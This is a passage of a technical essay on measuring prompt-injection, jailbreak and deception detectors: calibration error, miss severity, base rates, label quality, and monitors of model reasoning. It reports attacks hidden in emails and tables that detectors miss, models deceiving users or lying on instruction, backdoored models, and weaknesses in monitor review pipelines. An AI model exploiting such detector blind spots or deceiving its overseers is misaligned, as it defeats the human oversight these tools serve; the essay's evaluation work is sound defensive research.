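Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain probability calibration with a simple case: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of how far a detector departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it for attack scores, one sorts the cases into bins by score and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of attacks there. With *N* cases in total, and *n*ⱼ cases, a mean score of *s*ⱼ and a share of attacks *a*ⱼ in bin *j*,

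ECE = Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) × |*s*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ|.

Suppose a detector gives only two scores to 100 prompts:

| Score | Prompts | Attacks | Share of attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. Replacing the score 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.9 with 0.7 would reduce it to zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still flag the same 20 prompts and miss the same 16 of 30 attacks. A detector that gave every prompt a score of 0.3 would also have an ECE of zero, even though it couldn't distinguish attacks from other prompts.

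Setting a threshold doesn't require calibrated scores, because only the order of the scores matters. Calibrating them also doesn't control the false positive rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that two common calibration methods give no guarantee about that rate at any particular threshold.

Guard models are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them. Among the six that can classify prompts, the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts was 14.4%. Several models gave most of their answers with at least 90% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

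### Three detectors with frozen thresholds

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied how confident prompt-injection detectors are when they miss an attack. Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2, all as published. Each detector's threshold was set at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts from one dataset, then applied unchanged to five test sets.

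Two of the sets contain instructions hidden in emails and tables. In one, the instructions insert scams or misinformation. In the other, they hijack the form of the answer, for example by demanding emoji or a cipher. Biswas calls all five sets shifts, although the first comes from the same dataset as the threshold and the last has no attacks. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed and then the share of harmless cases flagged:

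| Test set | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8%, 1.0% | 53.2%, 1.0% | 83.7%, 1.0% |
| Hidden harmful text | 65.0%, 39.7% | 21.7%, 14.5% | 90.0%, 2.7% |
| Hidden hijacks | 69.3%, 39.7% | 69.3%, 14.5% | 96.7%, 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6%, 1.3% | 1.0%, 16.6% | 8.3%, 19.6% |
| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks | –, 46.0% | –, 19.2% | –, 13.0% |

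All three detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, so they did badly even before any shift. The good results on jailbreaks may not involve much of a shift. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector does not detect jailbreaks, yet it caught 86.4% of them here, probably because the developers trained it on this jailbreak dataset. The dataset is tagged on the download page, Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*.

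Biswas also checked whether the hidden instructions worked. Two small language models with no other defence obeyed 41% and 43% of them. Biswas found no clear sign that the attacks the detectors missed were weaker than the ones they caught.

To measure confidence, Biswas defines the severity of a detector's misses. Let *M* be the set of missed attacks and *p*ᵢ the attack probability that the detector gave to attack *i*. Then

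severity = (1/|*M*|) Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ), summed over the attacks in *M*.

Severity is close to 1 if the missed attacks have scores close to zero. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in all 11 combinations with at least ten misses, while the miss rate across the whole panel ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss an attack, they classify it as benign with near-certain confidence, however often they miss.

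### Rare attacks and the pooled error

An ordinary calibration test can fail to reveal such misses. On hidden harmful text, the larger Prompt Guard had an expected calibration error of 0.062 over attacks and harmless documents together, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The correct answer for an attack is always 1, so the second figure is the average of 1 − *p* over all the attacks, including those the detector caught.

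Biswas explains the difference with a short proof. Suppose *N* cases include *m* missed attacks, each with a score of at most *e*, and *k*ⱼ of these attacks fall in bin *j*. Counting them as attacks instead of harmless cases raises the share of attacks in the bin by *k*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ, so it changes the gap by at most that much. The bin has a weight of *n*ⱼ/*N* in the ECE, which makes the change in the ECE at most

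(*n*ⱼ/*N*) × (*k*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ) = *k*ⱼ/*N*.

The changes across all the bins add up to at most *m*/*N*. Severity is at least 1 − *e* regardless of *N*, because the formula leaves out the harmless cases.

A hundred missed attacks can add at most 0.1 to the pooled error in a set of 1,000 cases, and at most 0.0001 in a set of 1,000,000. If every missed attack has a score of 0.001, severity is 0.999 in both sets.

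The tiny error in the larger set is accurate, though. Suppose the harmless cases also have a score of 0.001. If that score were calibrated, one in every 1,000 cases would be an attack. The smaller set would then contain one attack, but it contains 100, so the score is much too low. The larger set would contain 1,000 attacks, but it also contains only 100, so the score is too high. When attacks are that rare, a prompt with a low score is very likely harmless, even if the detector misses every attack.

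*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes a measure that distinguishes these situations. Each wrong prediction counts as 1/(1 − confidence) and each correct one as zero, so the average over all cases is 1 for a calibrated detector. Here each miss, with a confidence of 0.999, counts as 1,000. The average is 100 in the smaller set, which indicates extreme overconfidence, and 0.1 in the larger one. The paper also proves that the ECE can stay below 1/*N* while the proposed measure grows without limit, so Biswas is right that a low ECE does not rule out dangerous overconfidence.

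In Biswas's data, the pooled error (0.062) is far lower than the error on attacks (0.907) mostly because attacks were rare. The set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so attacks made up 7.2% of the cases, and 7.2% of 0.907 is 0.065. A detector that gave every case a score of zero would have had a pooled error of 0.072, so 0.062 is a poor result on this set, although it looks good in isolation. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless documents, the pooled error would have been roughly 0.45.

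Measuring error on attacks alone can favor a detector that exaggerates, a problem statisticians know from weather and economic forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared a forecast that made the best use of the available information with one that deliberately exaggerated. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first forecast and 6.96 for the exaggerated one. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the exaggerated forecast looked better. Similarly, a detector that gave every prompt a score of 1 would have no error on attacks, while a perfectly calibrated score of 0.001 would have an error of 0.999 on the few attacks that received it. The error of 0.907 on attacks shows that they got low scores, but it is not by itself evidence of miscalibration.

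### Whether high severity means anything

A missed attack has a score below the threshold *t*, so severity can never be lower than 1 − *t*. Biswas acknowledges this limit, and it matters a great deal here because the thresholds are tiny. The fourth column gives the severity that would result if the missed attacks' scores were spread evenly between zero and the threshold:

| Detector | Threshold | Lowest possible severity | Severity with evenly spread scores | Reported severity |
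|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.999 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.021 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.990–0.996 |

Biswas replies that the missed attacks score below the threshold by a factor of two to thirty. But scores spread evenly between zero and the threshold would average half the threshold, which is already a factor of two. For the larger Prompt Guard on hidden instructions, where the factor is two, severity therefore adds almost no information beyond the threshold and the miss rate.

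The thresholds suggest saturation, meaning that a detector gives extreme scores to nearly everything. The larger Prompt Guard gave 99% of the harmless prompts a score below 0.004. The 47 hidden harmful texts it flagged also scored low, with a mean of about 0.12, which follows from the error of 0.907 and the severity of the other 13. A score of 0.12, read as a probability, would mean that these texts were probably harmless too.

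Low thresholds only partly explain the high severity. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested the same model at a threshold of 0.5, where severity could have been as low as 0.5. The missed attacks had a mean score of 0.0107, so severity was about 0.989. Another detector in that study, Jev, had a mean score of 0.163 on its misses. Severity can therefore distinguish between detectors at an ordinary threshold, and the first model's misses did have extremely low scores.

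Even so, severity can rise when a detector improves. If a detector misses two attacks, with scores of 0.001 and 0.4, severity is 0.80. If the operator then lowers the threshold enough to catch the second attack, severity rises to 0.999, even though the detector now misses only one. *Safety Reconstructed* uses a measure without this flaw, the share of all cases that a guard model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Catching an attack can't increase the number of misses this measure counts, but rare attacks still have little effect on it because it also divides by all cases.

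### What rescaling can repair

The standard way to make scores less extreme is temperature scaling. The developer converts the score to log odds, divides by a constant *T*, and converts the result back:

log(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = (1/*T*) × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A detector with a threshold of 0.004 misses an attack that scores 0.002. Rescaling with *T* = 3 raises the score to 0.112 and the threshold to 0.137. The detector still misses the attack, but the severity of the miss falls from 0.998 to 0.89. Biswas describes severity as an intrinsic property of the detector because it does not depend on how common attacks are, but rescaling can change it a lot without changing any decisions.

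If the threshold stays at 0.5, temperature scaling can't recover missed detections, because a score below 0.5 remains below 0.5 for any *T*. It recovered none of the misses in *From Detection to Decision*. It also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so AUROC stays the same.

Rescaling can make the scores better estimates of probability if the developer has labelled cases similar to the new ones. Guo and colleagues assume this similarity, and in one of their tests temperature scaling reduced an image classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on one dataset and also used it on the others. The average ECE on prompts fell by at most 2.2 points, and for two of the six guard models it did not fall.

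Rescaling a detector's scores cannot separate a harmless prompt from an attack if both have exactly the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of cases a score of practically 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

Extreme scores matter most when they decide which cases get a second check. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, cases with very low scores never reach the second detector. Biswas expects the same problem if operators send only uncertain cases to a human, but did not test this. Temperature scaling would not help a reviewer who has time for only the 100 least certain cases, because it would not change which cases those are.

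New thresholds did not help the three detectors either. When Biswas reset the thresholds on the harmless documents to bring the false positive rate back to 1%, ProtectAI missed 99.3% of the hidden hijacks, the larger Prompt Guard missed 96.0%, and the smaller one missed 100%. The detectors' AUROCs on this set were only 0.42 to 0.63, so they need different training.

Biswas contrasts them with a judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had an AUROC of 0.909 on the hijacks but missed 80.5% of them at its frozen threshold. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, but it is a failure of threshold setting. The judge flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so the threshold could have been lower, though lowering it would probably not have fixed the problem completely. If the scores for hijacks and harmless documents are normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.909 gives a detection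 rate of about 33% at a 1% false positive rate.

### Harmful wording and hidden instructions

To find out why the detectors missed so many hijacks, Biswas varied the wording of the instruction and its position separately. Some instructions had harmful wording and others had harmless wording, and each appeared either alone or inside a document. A detector that recognises hidden instructions should give high scores to both kinds inside a document. These are the mean scores:

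| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of a hidden instruction. The larger Prompt Guard's results fit this conclusion well, since its scores are much higher for harmful wording in both positions. Its developers may not have designed it to detect hidden instructions with harmless wording. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page describes training on a large corpus of known vulnerabilities, and a polite request to answer in emoji may not resemble any of them.

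ProtectAI can't be responding mainly to harmful content, because it gave standalone instructions a higher score when their wording was harmless. Its score for these instructions fell sharply when they were placed inside a document. To test whether the added length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with either coherent text or meaningless padding. The mean score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 with the same amount of padding, so length alone can't explain the drop. But ordinary text can't always lower the score, because ProtectAI also flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents.

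The mean scores also don't show how many attacks each detector would catch. The larger Prompt Guard's mean of 0.005 for harmless wording in a document is close to zero but above the detector's threshold of 0.004, so it doesn't indicate a complete failure. Biswas labels the experiment exploratory, and all the hidden instructions came from one benchmark, so the explanation needs a test on other data.

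## How base rates change what a flag means

An operator who sees a flag wants to know how likely the flagged prompt is to be an attack. This probability, called the detector's precision, depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector. A detector whose flags are nearly all correct in a published test can therefore be wrong about nearly every prompt it flags in a product, even at the same threshold, if attacks are much rarer there.

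### Bayes' rule for flags

Let π be the base rate, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate (FPR). Among *N* cases, π*N* are true cases, and the detector flags π*tN* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)*fN* of those. The share of true cases among all the flags is therefore

precision = π*t*/(π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

This is Bayes' rule. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of true cases for each harmless one:

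odds after a flag = π/(1 − π) × *t*/*f*.

A flag multiplies the odds by *t*/*f*, which medicine calls the positive likelihood ratio.

Take the linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-3, with its threshold set on real user messages. At the strict setting it caught 41.6% of attacks with a realised FPR of 0.4%, so a flag multiplies the odds by 104. At the looser setting it caught 68.3% with an FPR of 3.0%, and the multiplier is only 23. This table applies both settings to a million prompts:

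| Attacks per million prompts | Setting | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Strict | 42 | 4,000 | 1.0% |
| 100 | Looser | 68 | 30,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | Strict | 4,160 | 3,960 | 51% |
| 10,000 | Looser | 6,830 | 29,700 | 19% |
| 500,000 | Strict | 208,000 | 2,000 | 99% |
| 500,000 | Looser | 341,500 | 15,000 | 96% |

On the balanced test set in the last two rows, flags are nearly always right and the choice of setting seems to matter little. With 100 attacks per million, about 1 flag in 100 is right at the strict setting and 1 in 440 at the looser one. Moving to the looser setting catches 27 more attacks and adds 26,000 false flags, or about 970 for each extra attack caught.

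Half the flags would be right at this base rate if the false positive rate *f* equaled *t* × π/(1 − π), where *t* is the detection rate and π is the base rate. With a detection rate of 41.6%, *f* would have to be about 1 in 24,000, roughly a hundredth of the measured false positive rate.

The absence of a flag changes the odds much less than a flag does. At the strict setting, an unflagged prompt has a 0.006% chance of being an attack, compared with 0.01% before the probe runs.

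The table assumes the same mix of attacks as the test, where twelve families counted equally. The probe caught none of the SAA prompts at either setting, so if all 100 attacks were SAA prompts, every flag would be false. The strict FPR is also uncertain because it is based on only two flags among 500 prompts.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before people working on language models did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson acknowledges that he assumed these base rates, but they would have to be wrong by a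 large factor to change the conclusion.

Tests of AI detectors rarely come near such conditions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. In the test sets that contained both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, and no evaluation varied that share. The pooled test set in *From Detection to Decision* was 88.2% attacks, so a detector that flagged every case would have had 88.2% precision.

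### The spectrum effect

The table changes the base rate and keeps the detection rate and FPR fixed. Real populations with fewer attacks may also contain different attacks and different harmless prompts, which would change the detector's rates. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein first described it in 1978, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016).

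They explain that many diseases are a matter of degree. For example, a doctor diagnoses diabetes when blood sugar exceeds a cut-off, and the test measures blood sugar with some error, so people close to the cut-off are the most likely to get a wrong result. A study that compares very sick patients with very healthy ones includes few such people, so both its detection rate and its false positive rate look better than they would in an ordinary clinic.

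Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a detection rate of 97% and an FPR of 3%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms of a bacterial infection have one, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 78%. Another study tests the general population and finds a detection rate of 72% and an FPR of 8%, which gives a precision of 50% at the same base rate. A doctor who had read only the first study would be far too confident in a positive result, even when using the correct base rate.

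Many AI test sets resemble the first study because researchers take attacks from one collection and harmless prompts from another. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns about this design in medicine. Separate sampling doesn't measure the base rate, and it tends to select people whose disease status is unusually clear.

The study of hijacked agents shows that a detector's precision can depend heavily on the kind of harmless sessions it is run on, even when the threshold and base rate stay the same. One of the study's detectors, a logistic regression, caught 77.1% of hijacked sessions. It also flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its precision is 11.7% when all the others are ordinary and 3.9% when all the others are hard negatives.

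It is hard to predict whether the detection rate and FPR will rise or fall. Usher-Smith and colleagues expect both to be lower where a disease is rarer, because a larger share of sick people have mild cases and a larger share of healthy people have results far from the cut-off. Everyday traffic might similarly contain fewer borderline prompts than a test set. But when Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated instructions to real messages, the FPR usually rose, so an operator can't assume that everyday traffic will be easier to classify.

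### Estimating the base rate from flags

Operators seldom know the base rate, and they may hope to learn it from the flags. If *q* is the share of all cases that the detector flags, then

*q* = π*t* + (1 − π)*f*,

and solving for π gives

π = (*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for judge models. The numerator removes the flags expected from harmless cases alone, and the denominator corrects for missed cases.

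The formula works well if the flag rate is far above the FPR and badly if the two are close. In the example with 100 attacks per million prompts, the looser setting flags 3.0065% of prompts. With the exact FPR of 3.0%, the formula gives (3.0065 − 3.0)/(68.3 − 3.0), or the correct 0.01%. An assumed FPR of 2.9% gives 0.16%, which is 16 times the true rate, and an assumed FPR of 3.1% gives −0.14%.

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR therefore shifts the estimate by about 0.15 points. That hardly matters if 30% of prompts are attacks, but it is about 15 times a base rate of 0.01%. Scoring more traffic doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the assumed FPR. The shift also grows as *t* − *f* gets smaller, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable.

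*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to find similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers, then corrected the share of flagged pairs for the judge's errors. The correction replaces negative estimates with zero, which happens whenever the judge marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. A zero therefore means only that there were no more flags than false alarms alone would produce. The paper also notes that the correction assumes constant detection and false-positive rates across the dataset, which the spectrum effect makes doubtful.

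An upper limit on the base rate is easier to get. The flags include all detected true cases, so *q* is at least π*t*, and π can be at most *q*/*t* whatever the FPR is. A flag rate near zero therefore limits the true rate if the detection rate is known, so *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, goes too far in arguing that such a flag rate is uninformative. With a detection rate of 20%, similar to that study's rough figure for its judge, a base rate of 1.5% would produce no flags in 1,000 independent cases only about 5% of the time. But if the judge can't detect the kind of failure that actually occurs, *t* is close to zero and the limit is useless.

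### Claims that a share of transcripts is deceptive

Developers now publish estimates of how often their models deceive users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. AEI, a US think tank, quotes the card's figures for deceptive reasoning, which was present in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI's monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, had a precision of 81% and a detection rate of 84%.

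If 4.8% and 2.1% are the shares the monitor flagged, the true rate is the flag rate times precision, divided by the detection rate. For o3, that is 4.8% × 0.81/0.84, or 4.6%. The correction is small because the false alarms and the missed cases nearly cancel out.

But precision depends on the population being tested. If the 81% describes o3's responses, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.96%. With the same false positive and detection rates, an estimated 1.4% of GPT-5-thinking's responses are deceptive, and only 55% of its flags are right. Deception would then have fallen to less than a third of o3's rate, not to a little under half, as the raw figures suggest.

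If the 81% came instead from a labelled set in which one in five responses was deceptive, the implied FPR would be 4.9%. False alarms alone could then account for every flag on both models. The estimate for o3 therefore ranges from zero to 4.6%, depending on the base rate in the set used to measure precision.

An FPR of a few per cent is plausible for this kind of monitor. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tested models with backdoors that made them give false answers when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, its deception monitor flagged 2% to 5% of correct answers in the main experiments. This shows that a monitor can produce shares of this size with little or no deception, although it does not show that OpenAI's figures are wrong, because the monitor and models were different.

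False alarms matter much less in tests that provoke deception. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave models coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, 47% of o3's responses and 17% of GPT-5-thinking's counted as deceptive. If the false positive rate were 4.9% and the detection rate 84%, the corrected rates would be 53% and 15%. GPT-5-thinking's rate is clearly lower with or without the correction, although these rates describe impossible tasks, not ordinary use.

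Models can also be compared when the FPR is unknown. If the detector has the same rates on both models, the difference between their flag rates is (π₁ − π₂)(*t* − *f*), so false alarms can't reverse the order. But the detector's rates may differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 Thinking on representative prompts, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in this category and may affect the two models differently.

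The same card reports that a monitor rated 0.01% of coding-agent transcripts at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none at severity 4. If the monitor wrongly gave that rating to one harmless transcript in 10,000, all of these cases could be false alarms. The figure is more useful as an upper limit. The monitor's detection rate was 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, so misbehaviour of that kind probably occurs in no more than about 0.01% of transcripts. The limit is looser for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, because the monitor rated fewer than half of severity-3 cases that high when OpenAI removed the relevant category from its prompt.

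### A second review of flagged cases

A person or another detector can review the flagged cases. These form a much smaller population with a higher base rate, namely the first detector's precision. The odds after both stages are

π/(1 − π) × *t*₁/*f*₁ × *t*₂/*f*₂,

where *t*₂ and *f*₂ are the reviewer's rates on cases that the first detector has already flagged.

Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the flagged attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged harmless prompts. With 100 attacks per million prompts, review has these effects:

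| First stage | Cases to review | Attacks confirmed | Harmless prompts confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 4,000 | 37 | 200 | 16% |
| Looser setting | 30,000 | 61 | 1,500 | 4% |

The looser setting with review finds more attacks than the strict setting alone (61 instead of 42) and leaves fewer false flags (1,500 instead of 4,000), but it requires 30,000 reviews.

Review can't catch attacks that the first stage missed. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor rates at severity 3 or 4, so more than half of the unfamiliar severe cases in the experiment above would not have reached them. The monitor still rated 95% of such cases at severity 2 or higher, and OpenAI is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases from the lower levels.

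The calculation is too optimistic if the two stages make the same mistakes. A reviewer might wrongly confirm 5% of ordinary harmless prompts but 40% of those the first detector wrongly flagged, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. At the strict setting, the reviewer would then wrongly confirm 1,600 harmless prompts, and precision would be 2.3% instead of 16%.

Some overlap is likely even between detectors that work differently. In the study of hijacked agents, three detectors all flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary sessions. The logistic regression flagged 19.2% of all harmless sessions in the test, 27% of which were hard negatives. Imagine a second detector with the same rates on each group, whose errors are independent of the first's within each group. Multiplication gives a joint FPR of 19.2% × 19.2%, or 3.7%. Calculating it separately for each group gives

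0.727 × 0.118² + 0.273 × 0.387² = 5.1%.

The joint false positive rate is about 40% higher than the product of the two detectors' individual rates, only because some sessions are harder for both detectors. It is higher still if the detectors also tend to wrongly flag the same individual sessions.

When a flag from any one detector is enough, adding detectors helps less if they miss the same prompts. On Llama-3, at the 5% target, none of the four internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught more than 0.8% of the SAA prompts, and all four together could catch at most 1%. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt, so adding it to the linear probe would help far more than adding another internal detector. The combined false positive rate of the probe and windowed perplexity would be at most 7.8% (3.0% + 4.8%).

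Two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree on most cases whether or not either works, so a high rate of agreement is no evidence that they confirm each other. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared a deception probe with a judge that read the model's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B they agreed in 93.6% of cases, but the judge's F1 was zero, meaning it made no correct detections.

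### When low precision is acceptable

A detector with 1% precision can still be useful. If the operator only reviews flagged prompts, the strict setting in the example finds one attack for every 97 reviews. That is worthwhile if stopping an attack saves more than 97 times the cost of a review, which is easy to believe if a review costs a few cents and the attack seeks help with a serious crime. Switching to the looser setting takes about 975 more reviews for each additional attack found, so the switch is worthwhile only if stopping an attack saves more than about 975 times the cost of a review. The looser setting's average of 440 reviews per attack understates that cost because it includes the attacks the strict setting already finds.

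Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes the same point with fire alarms, most of which are false but cause little inconvenience compared with the lives they save. The article also describes a 2017 football final in Cardiff where police scanned about 170,000 faces, and 2,297 of the 2,470 people flagged were false matches. The precision of 7% is better than the probe's, but innocent people bore the consequences of the errors. An AI company can tolerate many more false alarms if it sends flagged prompts to a second detector than if it suspends the user's account.

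An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies instead. Several flags on one user can greatly raise the odds that the user is an attacker, but shared errors are again a problem. For example, a nurse who asks about overdoses every day may collect as many flags as an attacker.

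Axelsson doubts that human review stays reliable when most alarms are false. He expects a security officer to learn to ignore alarms, even when there are few enough to investigate. He thinks a system is hard to tolerate even when only half its alarms are false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships.

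## What the test labels record

Before testers can measure a detection rate, they have to label which cases count as positive. In tests of attack detectors, a positive label usually means that the prompt came from a collection of attacks. In tests of deception detectors, it often means that someone told the model to deceive. Operators care more about whether harm followed or whether the model meant to mislead anyone, and the labels may be weak evidence of either.

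### Attack prompts and harmful answers

Because many attack prompts fail, testers who want to measure harm must also label the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists four things that a "successful" attack can mean: the answer violates a policy, the model does not refuse, the answer gives useful help towards a forbidden goal, or someone demonstrably completes the task. The right definition depends on the type of harm. Instructions for a weapon may need to be correct and specific to be dangerous, while a harassing message is harmful as soon as the model writes it.

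The definition of harm can greatly change how many answers count as harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked HarmBench's labels, only 3 of 40 answers marked harmful met their stricter criterion of actionable harm. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%, but even at 20%, most answers marked harmful would not meet the criterion. The small, older models in their study may sometimes have complied without knowing enough to help, so a stronger model might give more dangerous answers to the same prompts.

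Automated labels can also understate harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on answers from four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human labelers counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it gave specific, actionable guidance, such as quantities or process steps. The evaluator missed 23.6% of these jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. Its false-positive rate was at most 4.6% for any model.

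Jailbreak evaluators use different criteria. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains that early studies searched answers for refusal phrases, so an answer with no refusal and no useful content counted as a successful attack. A toxicity classifier may flag a rude answer that ignores the request and miss dangerous instructions in neutral language. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), HarmBench requires an unambiguous instance of the forbidden behaviour. CourtGuard counts practical help even with a disclaimer, so its labels differed from HarmBench's on some answers that began with a refusal but then gave the guidance.

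An evaluator's verdict can also depend on which request it is given with the answer. *SoK* (2025) ran HarmBench's judge twice on the same answers to a disguised attack, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised prompt. The share judged harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. Some studies count individual answers, while others count requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the first method gives a success rate of 10%, while the second gives about 65% with ten attempts per request.

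These differences matter for detectors because the attacks they catch may not be the ones that work. A detector that flags 950 of 1,000 attack prompts prevents nothing if only the other 50 would have succeeded. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that, among harmful prompts, successful attacks tended to get lower harmfulness scores, based on the model's internals, than failed attacks. One plausible reason is that a good disguise hides a request's purpose from both the detector and the model's refusal mechanism. The evidence is limited because the three judges that decided which attacks had succeeded agreed poorly (a Fleiss κ of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and two of the target models had only 27 and 10 successful attacks.

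### Successful and failed lies

In his dataset of instructed lies, Kumar labelled every response to the deceptive instruction "deceptive" and then searched these responses for the correct answer. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of them contained it. Asked which mammal builds a lodge, for example, the model with 4 billion parameters praised the complex lodges of the beaver, although its instructions were to lie. Kumar kept such responses in the data to avoid selection bias and measured how well his probes separated each group from honest answers:

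| Model | AUROC, correct answer absent | AUROC, correct answer present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probes can evidently give a high score even when the answer isn't false. They may detect an intention to deceive, which a model could have even when it fails to produce a lie, or they may detect the instruction, much as a probe might detect an instruction to answer in French. Kumar considers both explanations possible but thinks the near-identical results favour the second. His results by layer also support it. In all four models, probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, and he suspects these early layers partly encode the system prompt. For this reason, he excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one.

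Whether a failed lie involves an intention to deceive depends on why it failed. If the model ignored the instruction to lie, it had no such intention, and a high score would be a false alarm. A model that tried to mislead but accidentally revealed the answer arguably did intend to deceive. Kumar's check does not distinguish between these cases.

The check can also mislabel responses. It counted "World War II" as a successful lie because the reference answer was "WWII", and it would count a response that mentioned the correct answer only to deny it as a failed lie. It also compares the response with the truth, although a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The smallest model avoided the correct answer most often, in 71.2% of cases compared with 59.2% for the 4B model, perhaps because it often didn't know the answer.

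The AUROCs show only that nearly all successful lies and nearly all failed lies score higher than honest answers. Successful lies could still score higher than failed ones, and comparing the two groups directly would test this. Data in which models deceive without being instructed to would help to decide between the two readings.

### How label errors change the measured rates

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases with a positive label, of which 300 are really harmless, and 1,000 with a negative label, of which 10 are really true cases. A detector flags 90% of true cases and 1% of harmless ones. Its measured rates are

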